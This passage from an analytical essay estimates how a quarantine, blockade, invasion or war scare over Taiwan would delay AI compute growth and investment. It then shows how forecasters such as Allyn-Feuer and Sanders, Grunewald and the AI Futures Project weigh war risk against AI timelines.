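| Invasion, Taiwan's output gone for three years or more | 13 units arrive each year | 139 | Just over 2 years | Roughly halves at first, for lack of hardware | Severe slowdown, possibly a winter |
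| US-China war with damage elsewhere | 19 units arrive in three years, and 20 existing units are lost | 99 | About 2.5 years | More than halves and stays low | Probably a winter |
| War scare | No chips lost, but companies order 60% fewer | 256 | Just under 2 years | Falls 60% | Winter, if it lasts |

### A quarantine of some weeks

Suppose a six-week quarantine delays some materials and cuts the world's supply of new AI chips by a tenth during that time. About 15 units would normally arrive in six weeks, so the loss is 1.5 units, or three days of growth. Even if all 15 units were lost, compute would be only a month behind at the end of the first year. Companies would have little reason to change their investment plans.

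This assumes that the quarantine ends quickly or that ships comply with it. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025) describes 26 war games that CSIS ran on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan set in 2028. In the mildest version, China used only its coast guard, maritime safety agency and maritime militia, which boarded ships without opening fire, while Taiwan's forces stayed in their own waters. Even so, only 13 percent of merchant ships got through, and by the ninth week Taiwan was producing less than half its normal electricity. A quarantine that Taiwan defies could therefore do as much damage as a blockade if it lasts two months.

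When Taiwan's navy and air force instead attacked the boarding ships, they destroyed hundreds of Chinese vessels within a few weeks, and conditions on the island were back to normal by week 14. But the players had agreed to keep China's navy out of that game. A real Chinese government would have had to choose between giving up and using its warships, so the main danger in a quarantine is escalation.

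### A six-month blockade that spares the fabs

A full blockade would stop flights as well as ships, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, so finished chips could not leave while the fabs were running. How long the fabs could run depends mostly on coal. In the CSIS games, Taiwan's natural gas ran out in about ten days. If nothing got through, electricity fell to 73 percent of normal in week 3, but chipmakers carried on as before because the government gave them priority. When coal ran out in week 9, electricity dropped to 24 percent of normal, and chip production stopped along with nearly all other manufacturing.

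Preparation could delay the fall in chip production. With two extra weeks of fuel, rationing and compulsory power savings, production did not drop to half until week 12. Taiwan's energy policy speeds up the fall. In a version where gas and renewables replaced nuclear power and some coal, production dropped to half in week 3. The main version assumed that Taiwan's last reactor was still running, but it closed in May 2025, so the real figure is a little worse than 24 percent.

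In a 26-week blockade, the fabs might work for eight weeks and stand idle for 18. Bloomberg Economics thinks it could take months to restart exports after that. If that takes three months, Taiwan loses about 31 weeks of output, and the chips made in the first eight weeks ship once flights resume. With Taiwan supplying 90 percent of new AI chips, the world loses about 70 of the 130 units it expected that year. The stock of AI chips ends the year at 160 units instead of 230, about five months behind.

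What happens next depends on whether Taiwan's chip industry has also stopped expanding. If production returns to its old schedule, compute is less than a month behind after three years, because a loss of 70 units is small once the stock is above 1,000. If every planned fab and production line opens seven months late, compute stays seven months behind. The actual delay would probably fall between the two, since ASML and other equipment makers could keep building machines during the blockade.

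Losing about 54 percent of a year's servers would cause a short slowdown. It would cut planned investment in data centres by roughly 30 percent, well short of a halving. Some weaker borrowers would probably fail, but the larger companies would know that the fabs still existed and would want to be first in line when they reopened.

### How long a blockade could last

The least certain part of that case is that the blockade would last six months and remain only a blockade. The CSIS games do not settle this, because their designers set most of them to run for 20 weeks. The designers also set no conditions for victory, since nobody can know how much hardship would make Taiwan or China give in.

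Five other games let the players escalate or negotiate as they liked, but covered only three to five weeks. Two escalated to missile strikes on the Chinese mainland and on American bases in the Pacific. Two moved towards a settlement, and in one of those Japan and China jointly escorted ships to Taiwan. In the remaining game, the United States blockaded Chinese trade from a distance, and China and Taiwan each tried to outlast the other. The participants were experienced officials, officers and scholars, but five short games are a small sample. The results suggest that a blockade would be unstable, but are little help in estimating how many months one might last.

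American intervention could restart the fabs before a blockade ended. In a scenario where China used only submarines and mines, a limited American force restored full electricity by week 7. In a harder scenario described in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), convoys had to sail through Chinese air and missile attacks. Electricity fell as low as 35 percent but recovered by the end of the 20-week scenario, after the United States and Taiwan had each lost more than 100 merchant ships. An airlift could keep people alive but would leave electricity at about 20 percent of normal, too little to make chips.

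Specialists differ on how long a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could last. Lonnie Henley, a former US defence intelligence officer quoted in The Cipher Brief's *China naval blockade of Taiwan*, thinks China could maintain one indefinitely by sealing Taiwan's ports and airfields instead of chasing ships at sea. Bloomberg Economics expects other countries to break the blockade, or China to end it, well within a year because of the economic damage and the risk of war. Both could be right, because Henley is describing what China's forces could do, while Bloomberg Economics is describing what its government would put up with.

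Judging by past blockades, a blockade of Taiwan could last anywhere from a month to several years. The American quarantine of Cuba in 1962 lasted about a month, the Soviet blockade of Berlin nearly a year, and the British blockade of Germany in the First World War more than four years. If a blockade of Taiwan lasted two years and no convoys got through, its effect on AI would be close to that of an invasion, even if every fab remained intact.

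### An invasion that removes Taiwan's output

If an invasion destroys the fabs and only 13 units arrive in each of the next three years, AI companies receive 39 of the 1,117 units they expected, bringing the stock to 139. The time horizon grows about 2.6-fold in those three years. At the old pace, that growth would have taken less than ten months, so AI is just over two years behind. The gap keeps widening until the chip supply is growing at its normal rate again.

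Annual investment would roughly halve in the first year because hardware would be scarce, and the shortage would last long enough for investors to find other uses for their money. This would be a severe slowdown, and it could become a winter if spending stays low once chips are available again. Premise 5 remains the weakest step in the argument.

Faster replacement would shorten the delay but still leave compute more than a year behind. If other fabs raised the yearly supply from 13 units to 33 in the second year and 52 in the third, the stock would reach 198 and compute would be 2.2 years behind. If supply returned to 130 units in the second year, a far faster recovery than existing fab plans allow, the stock would reach 373 and compute would be 1.4 years behind. Both scenarios fall well short of the almost 300 units that AI companies would have been expecting in the second year and the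 nearly 700 in the third.

Quick replacement would do more to reduce the risk of a winter. If 130 units were on sale in the second year, companies could resume spending before most investors had moved their money elsewhere. The scenario would then count as only a slowdown, rather than a slowdown that might become a winter.

AI that speeds up its own research could make an even larger difference. If the invasion came a year after AI had taken over software engineering, Gan's model implies a delay of only about a month, even if Taiwan never made another chip. A winter would also be less likely, because investors could see AI systems improving on existing hardware. But an invasion that came a year or two before AI took over software engineering would still cause most of the ordinary delay.

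### A war that spreads beyond Taiwan

A war between the United States and China could also stop memory production in South Korea and Japan. Suppose no new AI chips arrive in the first year, six units arrive in the second and 13 in the third. Suppose also that attacks on data centres and their power supplies destroy a fifth of the existing stock. After three years the world would have 99 units, almost the same as it started with, and AI would be about two and a half years behind.

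Damage to data centres accounts for little of this. Without it, the stock would be 119 units, and compute would be 2.8 years behind trend instead of 3.0. Losing a fifth of all working chips cancels about three months of normal growth, because the stock normally more than doubles every year. The loss of new supply does far more harm, so factories that make memory and chipmaking equipment matter more to AI's recovery than any single data centre.

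Losing so many data centres is also an extreme assumption. Bloomberg Economics assumes that neither country attacks the other's homeland, and none of the free-play CSIS games included strikes on the continental United States. Cyberattacks or sabotage of the power grid are more plausible, and would probably shut down many American data centres for days or weeks without ruining the chips.

Taiwan's power supply would be much harder to protect. In the first CSIS game of an all-out war, Chinese bombing cut the island's electricity to 13 percent of normal in the worst week, and supply had not fully recovered after 20 weeks. When the designers assumed that Taiwan had strengthened its grid beforehand, electricity fell only to 73 percent. An undamaged fab might therefore stay closed long after convoys had restored the island's fuel supply.

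This scenario is the most likely to satisfy all five premises. Investors would face a world recession, heavy losses on data-centre loans and several years with little hardware to buy. Governments would probably keep a few military AI projects going, perhaps very expensive ones, but universities, startups and most commercial developers would have neither chips nor money. The field as a whole would shrink, so an AI winter is the most likely result.

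This conclusion assumes the war does lasting damage outside Taiwan. If the fighting ended within a few months and Korean and Japanese factories soon reopened, the outcome would be closer to that of an invasion. None of these estimates covers nuclear war.

### A war scare that crashes AI finance

In the last case, TSMC loses no output, but investors decide that war is likely and companies cut their orders for chips and data centres by 60 percent. If they buy only 52 units a year for three years, the stock reaches 256 units, compute is 1.9 years behind, and AI is delayed by almost as long. A crash in AI finance could therefore slow AI progress nearly as much as an invasion.

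A war scare would amount to an AI winter only if it kept investors frightened for more than a year, which past scares have not done. In August 2022, China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. ChatGPT appeared less than four months later and started the present boom. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Iran War Chokepoints Begin to Cast Doubt on Global Chip Supply* reported growing alarm among investors and chip executives, but AI companies kept increasing their spending.

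A worse scare could have a larger effect, especially now that the industry has borrowed so much. However, cash-rich companies would have strong reasons to keep buying. If their rivals cancelled orders, they could get chips sooner and perhaps more cheaply, and they might want to stockpile them in case war did come. A 60 percent cut would require both the largest cloud companies and their lenders to lose confidence. A scare about Taiwan probably could not cause that unless investors already doubted that AI would be profitable.

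### A published story of stalled AI

*AI 2027*, the best-known scenario for rapid AI progress, has no such interruption, but it was meant as a fast case. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of the scenario, compares it to an 80th-percentile fast scenario and says that several team members expect slower progress. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, an organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, criticises the scenario as unrealistically smooth. It mentions a war over Taiwan among the shocks that could intervene, and argues that bad shocks can slow AI more than good ones can speed it up.

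*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025), a reply to *AI 2027*, keeps most of that scenario's technical assumptions but changes the politics. A trade war in 2025 becomes a second Great Depression, and most AI companies close or come close to bankruptcy. By early 2026 the United States gets few chips from Taiwan, and OpenBrain, the fictional American leader, reuses old ones because it no longer has serious rivals at home. China invades Taiwan late that year, and TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory. New foundries will take more than four years to build.

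AI keeps improving for about another year. DeepCent, the fictional Chinese leader, builds a model slightly better than its best human researcher and expects it to do the work of thousands of new staff. But copies of the model think too much alike, so together they add only as much as about ten very fast colleagues and make research three times faster. By the end of 2027 progress is very slow, and the world is heading for what the story calls a new AI winter.

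By the definition used here, *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* comes closest to a winter in 2025, when a depression drives investors away before anyone has attacked Taiwan. The later invasion causes a slowdown rather than a winter. In the last pages, investors are growing confident again and billions of dollars are going into more efficient methods and new kinds of computer, even though the chip supply has not recovered.

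The depression is the least convincing part of the story. It has already failed as a forecast, since AI investment more than doubled in 2025 and Taiwan's chips kept arriving, though Yitz never presented it as the most likely future. The invasion could still happen later, and it would affect compute much like the invasion described above. The result would then depend heavily on the claim that thousands of AI researchers are worth only about ten people. If they were worth even a few hundred, AI might keep improving quickly on its existing chips.

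Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, commented that the outcome was plausible but that the story ended too soon. It stops about a year after the invasion, when no one could yet tell a long slowdown from a lasting winter.

### Would an invasion hand China the lead?

Another online response to *AI 2027* estimates how an invasion would affect the race between OpenBrain and DeepCent. In its model, OpenBrain has about nine times as much compute as DeepCent in May 2025, but DeepCent's compute grows fivefold a year and OpenBrain's 3.4-fold. Without a war, DeepCent would catch up around the beginning of 2031. An invasion in 2026 would cut the flow of new chips to American companies by a factor of 12 to 18. The US government could respond by giving OpenBrain the chips of its American rivals, which would multiply OpenBrain's compute by 2.5, but this could be done only once.

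The result depends on how strongly research relies on compute. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, OpenBrain's early lead matters a great deal, and the company stays ahead unless China steals its best model. If China does steal the model, the American lead is eight months if the invasion happens in November 2026, but only three months if it happens in March. If research speed is directly proportional to compute, the lead disappears around May 2028 or a little later, when the two companies have completed the same amount of work.

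These figures probably exaggerate China's gains. In the model, an invasion forces both countries to rely on domestic chips, yet DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold a year. Chinese developers also use Taiwanese chips, and Chinese factories could hardly expand that fast during a war. If their compute grew twofold a year instead, OpenBrain would keep a large lead for much longer.

The model also overestimates how quickly American production would recover. After the initial cut, the flow of new chips resumes growing 3.4-fold a year, so it returns to its prewar level in two to two and a half years. Factories outside Taiwan would probably need about five years to get there. Each of the two errors inflates a different country's compute, so correcting both would leave each country with much less than the model predicts. Because the model leaves out money, it can show a slowdown or a change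 of leader but not an AI winter.

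## How forecasters weigh a war against continued scaling

The longer a forecaster expects transformative AI to take, the more weight they should give to a war over Taiwan. If the risk of war is 5 percent a year and transformative AI has an even chance of arriving within three years, war has roughly a one-in-five chance of coming first. If the wait is more than a decade, that chance is about even. Few published forecasts make this comparison. Some include the risk of war as one factor in a longer calculation or estimate the chance of an AI winter directly. Others describe scenarios without giving odds, or leave war out.

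### Multiplying the risk in

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) treat the question most explicitly in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, an essay contest entry. They listed ten things that must happen for AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They then estimated the chance of each, given the ones before it, and multiplied the results.

| What must happen by 2043 | Chance |
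|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI systems do not themselves cause a delay | 90% |
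| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 40 percent chance of a severe war by 2042, and a 75 percent chance that such a war would delay transformative AI past that date. Multiplying the two gives a 30 percent chance that war derails transformative AI, which leaves a 70 percent chance of avoiding a derailment. They considered a Chinese invasion of Taiwan the most likely cause.

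The 40 percent is a judgement based on earlier forecasts. Six skilled forecasters had given a 14 percent chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years, which becomes 36 percent over 15 years if the yearly risk is constant. A figure based on a poll of international relations scholars was much higher, at 71 percent, but it treated the share of scholars who expected a conflict in the next year as the probability of one. If 8 percent of a panel expects a war, the panel's average estimate of the chance may be much higher or lower than 8 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards the lower forecasts, then raised their estimate because they thought rapid AI progress would make war more likely.

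Their 40 percent over two decades is less than 3 percent a year, so it is not an alarmist figure. A constant 5 percent a year would give about 64 percent over the same period.

War makes almost no difference to their conclusion. Removing that factor would raise their estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2043 from 0.40 to 0.57 percent, while removing the requirement for low running costs would raise it to 2.5 percent. The effect of war is small only because the other nine factors leave so little probability for it to reduce. The same factor would lower a forecast of 50 percent to 35 percent.

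### What the critics said

Multiplying the probabilities of many uncertain steps tends to produce a small number whatever the subject. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged this and cited a well-known failure. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver suggested that Donald Trump had about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six stages with a 50 percent chance each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably strong, so his chance of surviving the sixth should be better than 50 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believed they had avoided this mistake by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded.

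One critic replied in an online discussion that the forecasters had not done so for war. Their fifth step requires a massive expansion of chip production. The critic argued that with so many new fabs, Taiwan would probably make a much smaller share of the chips, and losing it would do less damage. The forecasters called this a great criticism and accepted that they might have relied too much on the present distribution of factories.

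The criticism is right, but it would hardly change their total. If a severe war in that world had a 40 percent chance of pushing transformative AI past 2042, instead of 75 percent, the chance of avoiding derailment by war would rise from 70 to 84 percent, and the total from 0.40 to 0.48 percent. The forecaster who started at 50 percent would end at 42 percent instead of 35.

But more fabs would not necessarily mean more spare capacity. In another exchange, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagined a boom in 2035 in which Nvidia dominated production at both TSMC and Samsung. If TSMC's fabs then stopped, Nvidia could not move its orders to Samsung, because its chips would already fill Samsung's fabs. The loss would still be smaller than it would be today if Samsung had a larger share of the total, but nobody could make up for it quickly.

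The timing also caused confusion, because if the first five steps are complete only just before 2043, as their low odds imply, a war would have little time to interfere. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that the war would come earlier, in a world otherwise on course to succeed, which makes the calculation coherent. They expected any success before 2043 to come near the end of the period, so they thought a delay of only a few years could matter a great deal. In the discussion they put the chance that losing TSMC would cause a miss at perhaps 50 percent, lower than the 75 percent in their essay for severe wars in general.

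The most damaging objection was that their list contains only shocks that slow AI down. The same critic proposed three that could speed it up: an international race to build AI, a breakthrough made by an early but expensive AI, and an investment boom. On the essay's figures, AI is on course in only about 1 percent of futures, so even a small chance that a shock puts it on course in the other 99 percent greatly raises the overall probability. Giving each of the three shocks a 5 percent chance raises it from 0.4 to about 14 percent, and giving each a 1 percent chance raises it to about 3 percent. In reply, they agreed that including such shocks was very reasonable and would lead to much higher numbers.

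A war over Taiwan could slow AI progress by cutting off chips, but it might also speed it up by starting a government race to build AI. The wartime programmes of the 1940s suggest that the loss of chips would usually matter more. An estimate of the delay from a war should still subtract the cases in which the government race outweighs the loss of chips, rather than assume that no severe war would speed AI up.

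### Estimating the chance of a winter directly

In 2023, Grunewald estimated a 5 percent chance that AI investment would halve by 2030, without multiplying a long series of probabilities. The forecast was a reply to William Eden, who had predicted a new AI winter in a Twitter thread.

Eden argued that AI systems were too unreliable for most valuable work and would not improve enough to change that. He expected the world's available compute to grow by at most another 100-fold. He also doubted that AI products would make much money, because answering a question with ChatGPT cost several times as much as a web search. He cited a war between the United States and China over Taiwan as one way the fragile chip supply could fail.

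Grunewald thought an AI winter would most likely begin because AI stopped becoming more useful. That could happen if scaling stopped working, models never learned to handle unfamiliar situations, or developers ran out of good data. Grunewald considered great-power conflict and economic collapse possible but less likely causes.

Most of Eden's case has held up poorly. AI agents now complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, and investment in AI companies has soared. Compute may soon pass his limit. At Stanford HAI's estimated growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the world's stock of AI chips has grown more than 80-fold since he wrote. His doubts about profit are harder to dismiss. In early 2023, OpenAI reportedly expected $1 billion of revenue in 2024. By March 2026 its revenue was running at about $25 billion a year, but high revenue does not show that the data centres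 will repay their cost.

Eden's point about Taiwan is as strong as it was in 2023. TSMC has since opened a fab in Arizona, but the industry now has far more money invested in plans that depend on the company's output from Taiwan.

Grunewald's forecast has done better so far, since there has been no winter. But the 5 percent now looks too low for the remaining years because of the risk of war alone. An invasion risk of 5 percent a year adds up to 14 percent over 2027, 2028 and 2029. Grunewald's test would count a halving even if its only cause were a shortage of servers to buy. If half of all invasions met the test, they would contribute 7 percentage points before counting any other cause.

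War adds less to the probability of an AI winter under the stricter definition, which requires investment to stay low even after chip supplies recover. If a quarter of invasions led to such a winter, they would add 3 to 4 percentage points. Grunewald's ranking of the causes might then still be right, but war would no longer be a minor cause.

### Describing futures without giving odds

Official reports usually avoid probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents four scenarios for AI in 2030 and calls all of them plausible. The scenarios come from the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026).

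| Scenario | AI in 2030 | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks of some hours quickly, but makes many errors and needs much human support | Training brings smaller gains, compute is hard to get, investment drops, or no major new methods appear |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant | Old methods still bring gains, but investors see lower returns and hardware, data and energy run short |
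| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Compute, data and methods keep improving |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | AI contributes more and more to its own development |

The scenario does not list war as a cause of a stall, but it does list a lack of compute and a fall in investment, either of which a war over Taiwan could cause. It does not separate a world with eager investors and no chips from one with plenty of chips and no investors.

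The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* comes closest to the subject in discussing geopolitical fragmentation. It says fragmentation could limit access to computing power or trigger large national investments, and that both the direction and size of the effect are uncertain. That is too cautious for a full invasion, because governments can raise spending within weeks but new fabs take years. The effect on compute would be strongly negative for some time.

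A ministry can use scenarios without odds to check whether its plans would survive a stall. But it can't use them to decide how much to spend on preparing for one, because a 2 percent risk and a 30 percent risk may justify very different budgets. And no one can tell later whether the judgement was good, since any of the four outcomes would fit it.

The fixed date causes another problem for a risk like war. The four scenarios describe how capable AI is in 2030, and a war's effect on that depends on when it starts. Suppose AI advances quickly until the middle of 2029 and can almost do month-long tasks when China invades Taiwan. In 2030 the world might still match the "progress continues" scenario, even though the supply of new chips had collapsed. If China invaded in 2027 instead, the same shortage might lead to the "progress slows" scenario.

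Other scenario sets focus mostly on technical limits. In *Plateau*, one of the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, a shortage of training data holds AI back and American investment stalls. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes conflict among its uncertainties, but as something competition over AI might make worse.

### Leaving war out, or making AI the reason for it

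*AI 2027* and its successors are far more detailed than the official reports, but they say less about a war that starts for reasons unrelated to AI. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, the Chinese leadership in *AI 2027* considers invading or blockading Taiwan only in response to America's lead in compute. In another scenario discussed in the essay, China blockades the island in 2034, after American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects. The summary of *AI 2027* mentions Taiwan mainly as a source of chips that China smuggles in to build a huge data centre.

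AI 2027 could reasonably leave out an unrelated war because the scenario was set so close to its publication date. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. They considered 2027 one of the most likely years for AI to take off, though lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median was already somewhat later by publication. Adding a war with a 5 percent chance of happening in each year would have made the story less plausible.

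A forecast also has to cover the later years. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* accepts models that ignore outside shocks, as long as forecasters say so clearly and estimate how likely the shocks are. When it was published, it criticized the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, for doing neither in forecasts meant to take everything into account.

In the comments, Kokotajlo objected to a different claim, that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* now expected AI to take off in the 2030s. He thought this misrepresented their views. The essay's author had relied on one set of inputs to the group's model, which gave 2034 as the date for superintelligence, and responded by changing the text to refer only to some of the forecasters. If Kokotajlo's earlier dates are right, the essay's warning about war is less important but still relevant.

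In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project admits that it had not made clear whether its dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of the forecasters assumed they did not. All its dates are now conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible.

The update gives government intervention as an example of an excluded slowdown, and a war that cut off chips would presumably be excluded too. This meets the essay's first request, at least in general terms, but not the second, because the update gives no odds that the condition will hold. A reader who takes the group's median as a prediction of when AI will arrive is therefore likely to expect it too early.

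The AI Futures Project's latest scenario, *AI 2040*, is even less of a prediction, because it recommends a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Friedman complains in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario treats Taiwan as a side issue, although the plan needs inspectors to account for about 99 percent of the world's AI compute.

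The plan would also leave much more time for a war to start. At a constant 5 percent a year, the chance of an invasion is about 19 percent by the end of 2030 and about 51 percent by the end of 2040. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might make war less likely, but it would have to cut the yearly risk to about 1.5 percent to keep the chance by the end of 2040 at 19 percent. The added risk doesn't necessarily rule out the plan, which is meant to make AI safer, but it is a reason to treat peace over Taiwan as one of the plan's requirements.

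### Which would come first?

A simple calculation connects the date of transformative AI to the importance of war. Let w be the hazard rate of war and a the hazard rate of transformative AI, and suppose that both stay constant and do not affect each other. The chance that neither has happened by time t is

e^(−(w + a)t)

In the next short interval, dt, the chance of war is w dt. Adding up the chance that war comes first over all future times gives

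∫ w e^(−(w + a)t) dt = w / (w + a)

If war has a 5 percent chance of starting each year and transformative AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving, the chance that war comes first is 5/25, or 20 percent. If both have a 5 percent chance each year, they are equally likely to come first.

| Yearly chance of transformative AI | Median wait | War first, at 2% a year | War first, at 5% a year | War first, at 10% a year |
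|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4 years | 5% | 11% | 20% |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 9% | 20% | 33% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 29% | 50% | 67% |

The table uses yearly chances as if they were continuous rates, which makes little difference. An exact conversion changes the 20 percent to 19.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures suited people who thought that AI would need most of the two decades to 2043. They advised anyone who expected transformative AI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment estimates substantially, so a forecaster can't simply copy their 70 percent into a model that has AI arriving in 2030.

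The chance of transformative AI is probably low for the next few months and higher a few years from now, rather than constant, but this does not change the result much. If transformative AI were certain to arrive in exactly 3.1 years, the chance of a war before then would be about 15 percent instead of 20. If it were certain to arrive in 13.5 years, the chance of a war before then would still be 50 percent.

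The assumption that the two risks are independent matters more. If Ben Thompson is right that a large American lead in AI could provoke a Chinese attack, war is more likely when AI advances quickly. Suppose AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving each year, and its rapid progress doubles the risk of war to 10 percent a year. The chance that war comes first is then 33 percent, the same as for a forecaster who expects slower AI and a lower risk of war. Short timelines still make war less important, but by less than the 5 percent column suggests.

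A war that comes before transformative AI also would not necessarily delay it seriously. A quarantine might delay AI progress by a few days. In Gan's model, even an invasion would matter much less once AI had taken over software engineering. It may therefore be more useful to forecast whether a war will come before automated coding than whether it will come before transformative AI.

### What current timelines imply

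The AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone it calls Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

The mid-2026 update moved these dates only slightly earlier. The AI Futures Project compared reality with *AI 2027* and found that AI was advancing at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. At 75 percent, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo adds that at 60 percent it would arrive in early 2028.

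The group also extrapolated from the length of tasks that AI can do, how much it speeds up programmers, and the revenue of AI companies, and got similar dates from all three. These estimates are not entirely independent, because the same people chose the inputs and used the same model to convert them into dates. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have favoured numbers that confirmed their views, though they tried to choose the numbers before looking at the results.

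Other forecasters expect less progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated how likely AI was to make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among AI forecasting experts and 8 percent among skilled general forecasters. These estimates concern the speed of progress, so they can't be converted into a date for transformative AI. But someone who shares the general forecasters' doubts should expect a longer wait and worry more about what might interrupt progress in the meantime.

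Even forecasters who expect AI soon accept that it could take longer, so the risk of war still matters. Brendan, a member of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of Automated Coder arriving by January 2030 at 60 percent, and by January 2035 at 80 percent. The group's model gave him 70 and nearly 90 percent, which he considered too confident. The table combines his estimates with a 5 percent yearly risk of war, starting in January 2027. It assumes a typical wait of 1.5 years if Automated Coder arrives before 2030, 5.5 years if it arrives between 2030 and 2035, and 15 years if it arrives later.

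| Arrival of Automated Coder without a war | Chance of this | Chance that war comes first in this case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2030 | 60% | 7% | 4 points |
| From 2030 to the end of 2034 | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Later | 20% | 54% | 11 points |
| All cases | 100% | | 20% |

More than half the risk comes from the cases in which AI takes longest, although these have only a 20 percent chance of happening. The median alone doesn't show this. Brendan's median must fall before January 2030, and the chance of a war before then is at most 14 percent.

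The total is sensitive to what happens after 2034. It would fall to about 17 percent if the late cases took 10 years instead of 15, and it would also fall if the yearly risk of war declined over time. The near-term risk may be below 5 percent, since American officials now think an invasion before 2028 is unlikely. For someone with short timelines, 20 percent is probably nearer the top of the reasonable range than the middle, unless AI itself provokes the war.

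A more demanding milestone raises the figure again. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders required AI that could do physical work through cheap robots, as well as work at a computer. A forecaster who expects Automated Coder in 2028, but such robots only in the late 2030s, could reasonably treat war as a small risk to the first forecast and a large risk to the second.

### A median with and without war

A forecaster can leave war out of the main model and still report how war would change the forecast. This requires three more numbers: the yearly risk of a serious war, the delay such a war would cause, and the median forecast after including both.

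For example, suppose one forecaster thinks transformative AI has a 16 percent chance of arriving each year if there is no war, and another thinks it has a 5 percent chance. Both put the risk of an invasion at 5 percent a year. Both also think an invasion would delay transformative AI by four years if it came first. That is longer than the two-year gap in the compute-slowdown model after three years, because they expect the shortage to continue.

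| | Short timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of transformative AI without war | 16% | 5% |
| Chance that war comes first | 23% | 50% |
| Median without war | End of 2030 | Mid-2040 |
| Median including the risk of war | Mid-2031 | Mid-2042 |
| Median if war starts at the end of 2028, before transformative AI | End of 2036 | Mid-2046 |

Including war moves the short-timeline forecaster's median by only about seven months, because in most cases AI arrives before a war. It moves the long-timeline forecaster's median by about two years.

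The date in the last row, 2036, is six years later than the median without war, 2030, but the war accounts for only four of those years. The other two come from knowing that AI had not arrived by the end of 2028, which would have pushed the date back even in peacetime. Reporting only the two dates would therefore overstate the delay caused by war in the model.

Forecasters should report the latest plausible dates as well as the median. Without war, the short-timeline forecaster is 90 percent sure that transformative AI will arrive by early 2040. Including war delays that date by more than two years, to mid-2042. Someone deciding whether a policy or an investment needs to last into the 2040s would learn little from the seven-month change in the median.

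Keeping the numbers separate also lets readers replace the ones they dispute. Someone who thinks the delay would be only one year can change that number without rejecting the forecaster's view of AI. If a new crisis raised the risk of invasion to 10 percent a year, the short-timeline median would be delayed by another ten months, to the first half of 2032, even with no change in AI research.
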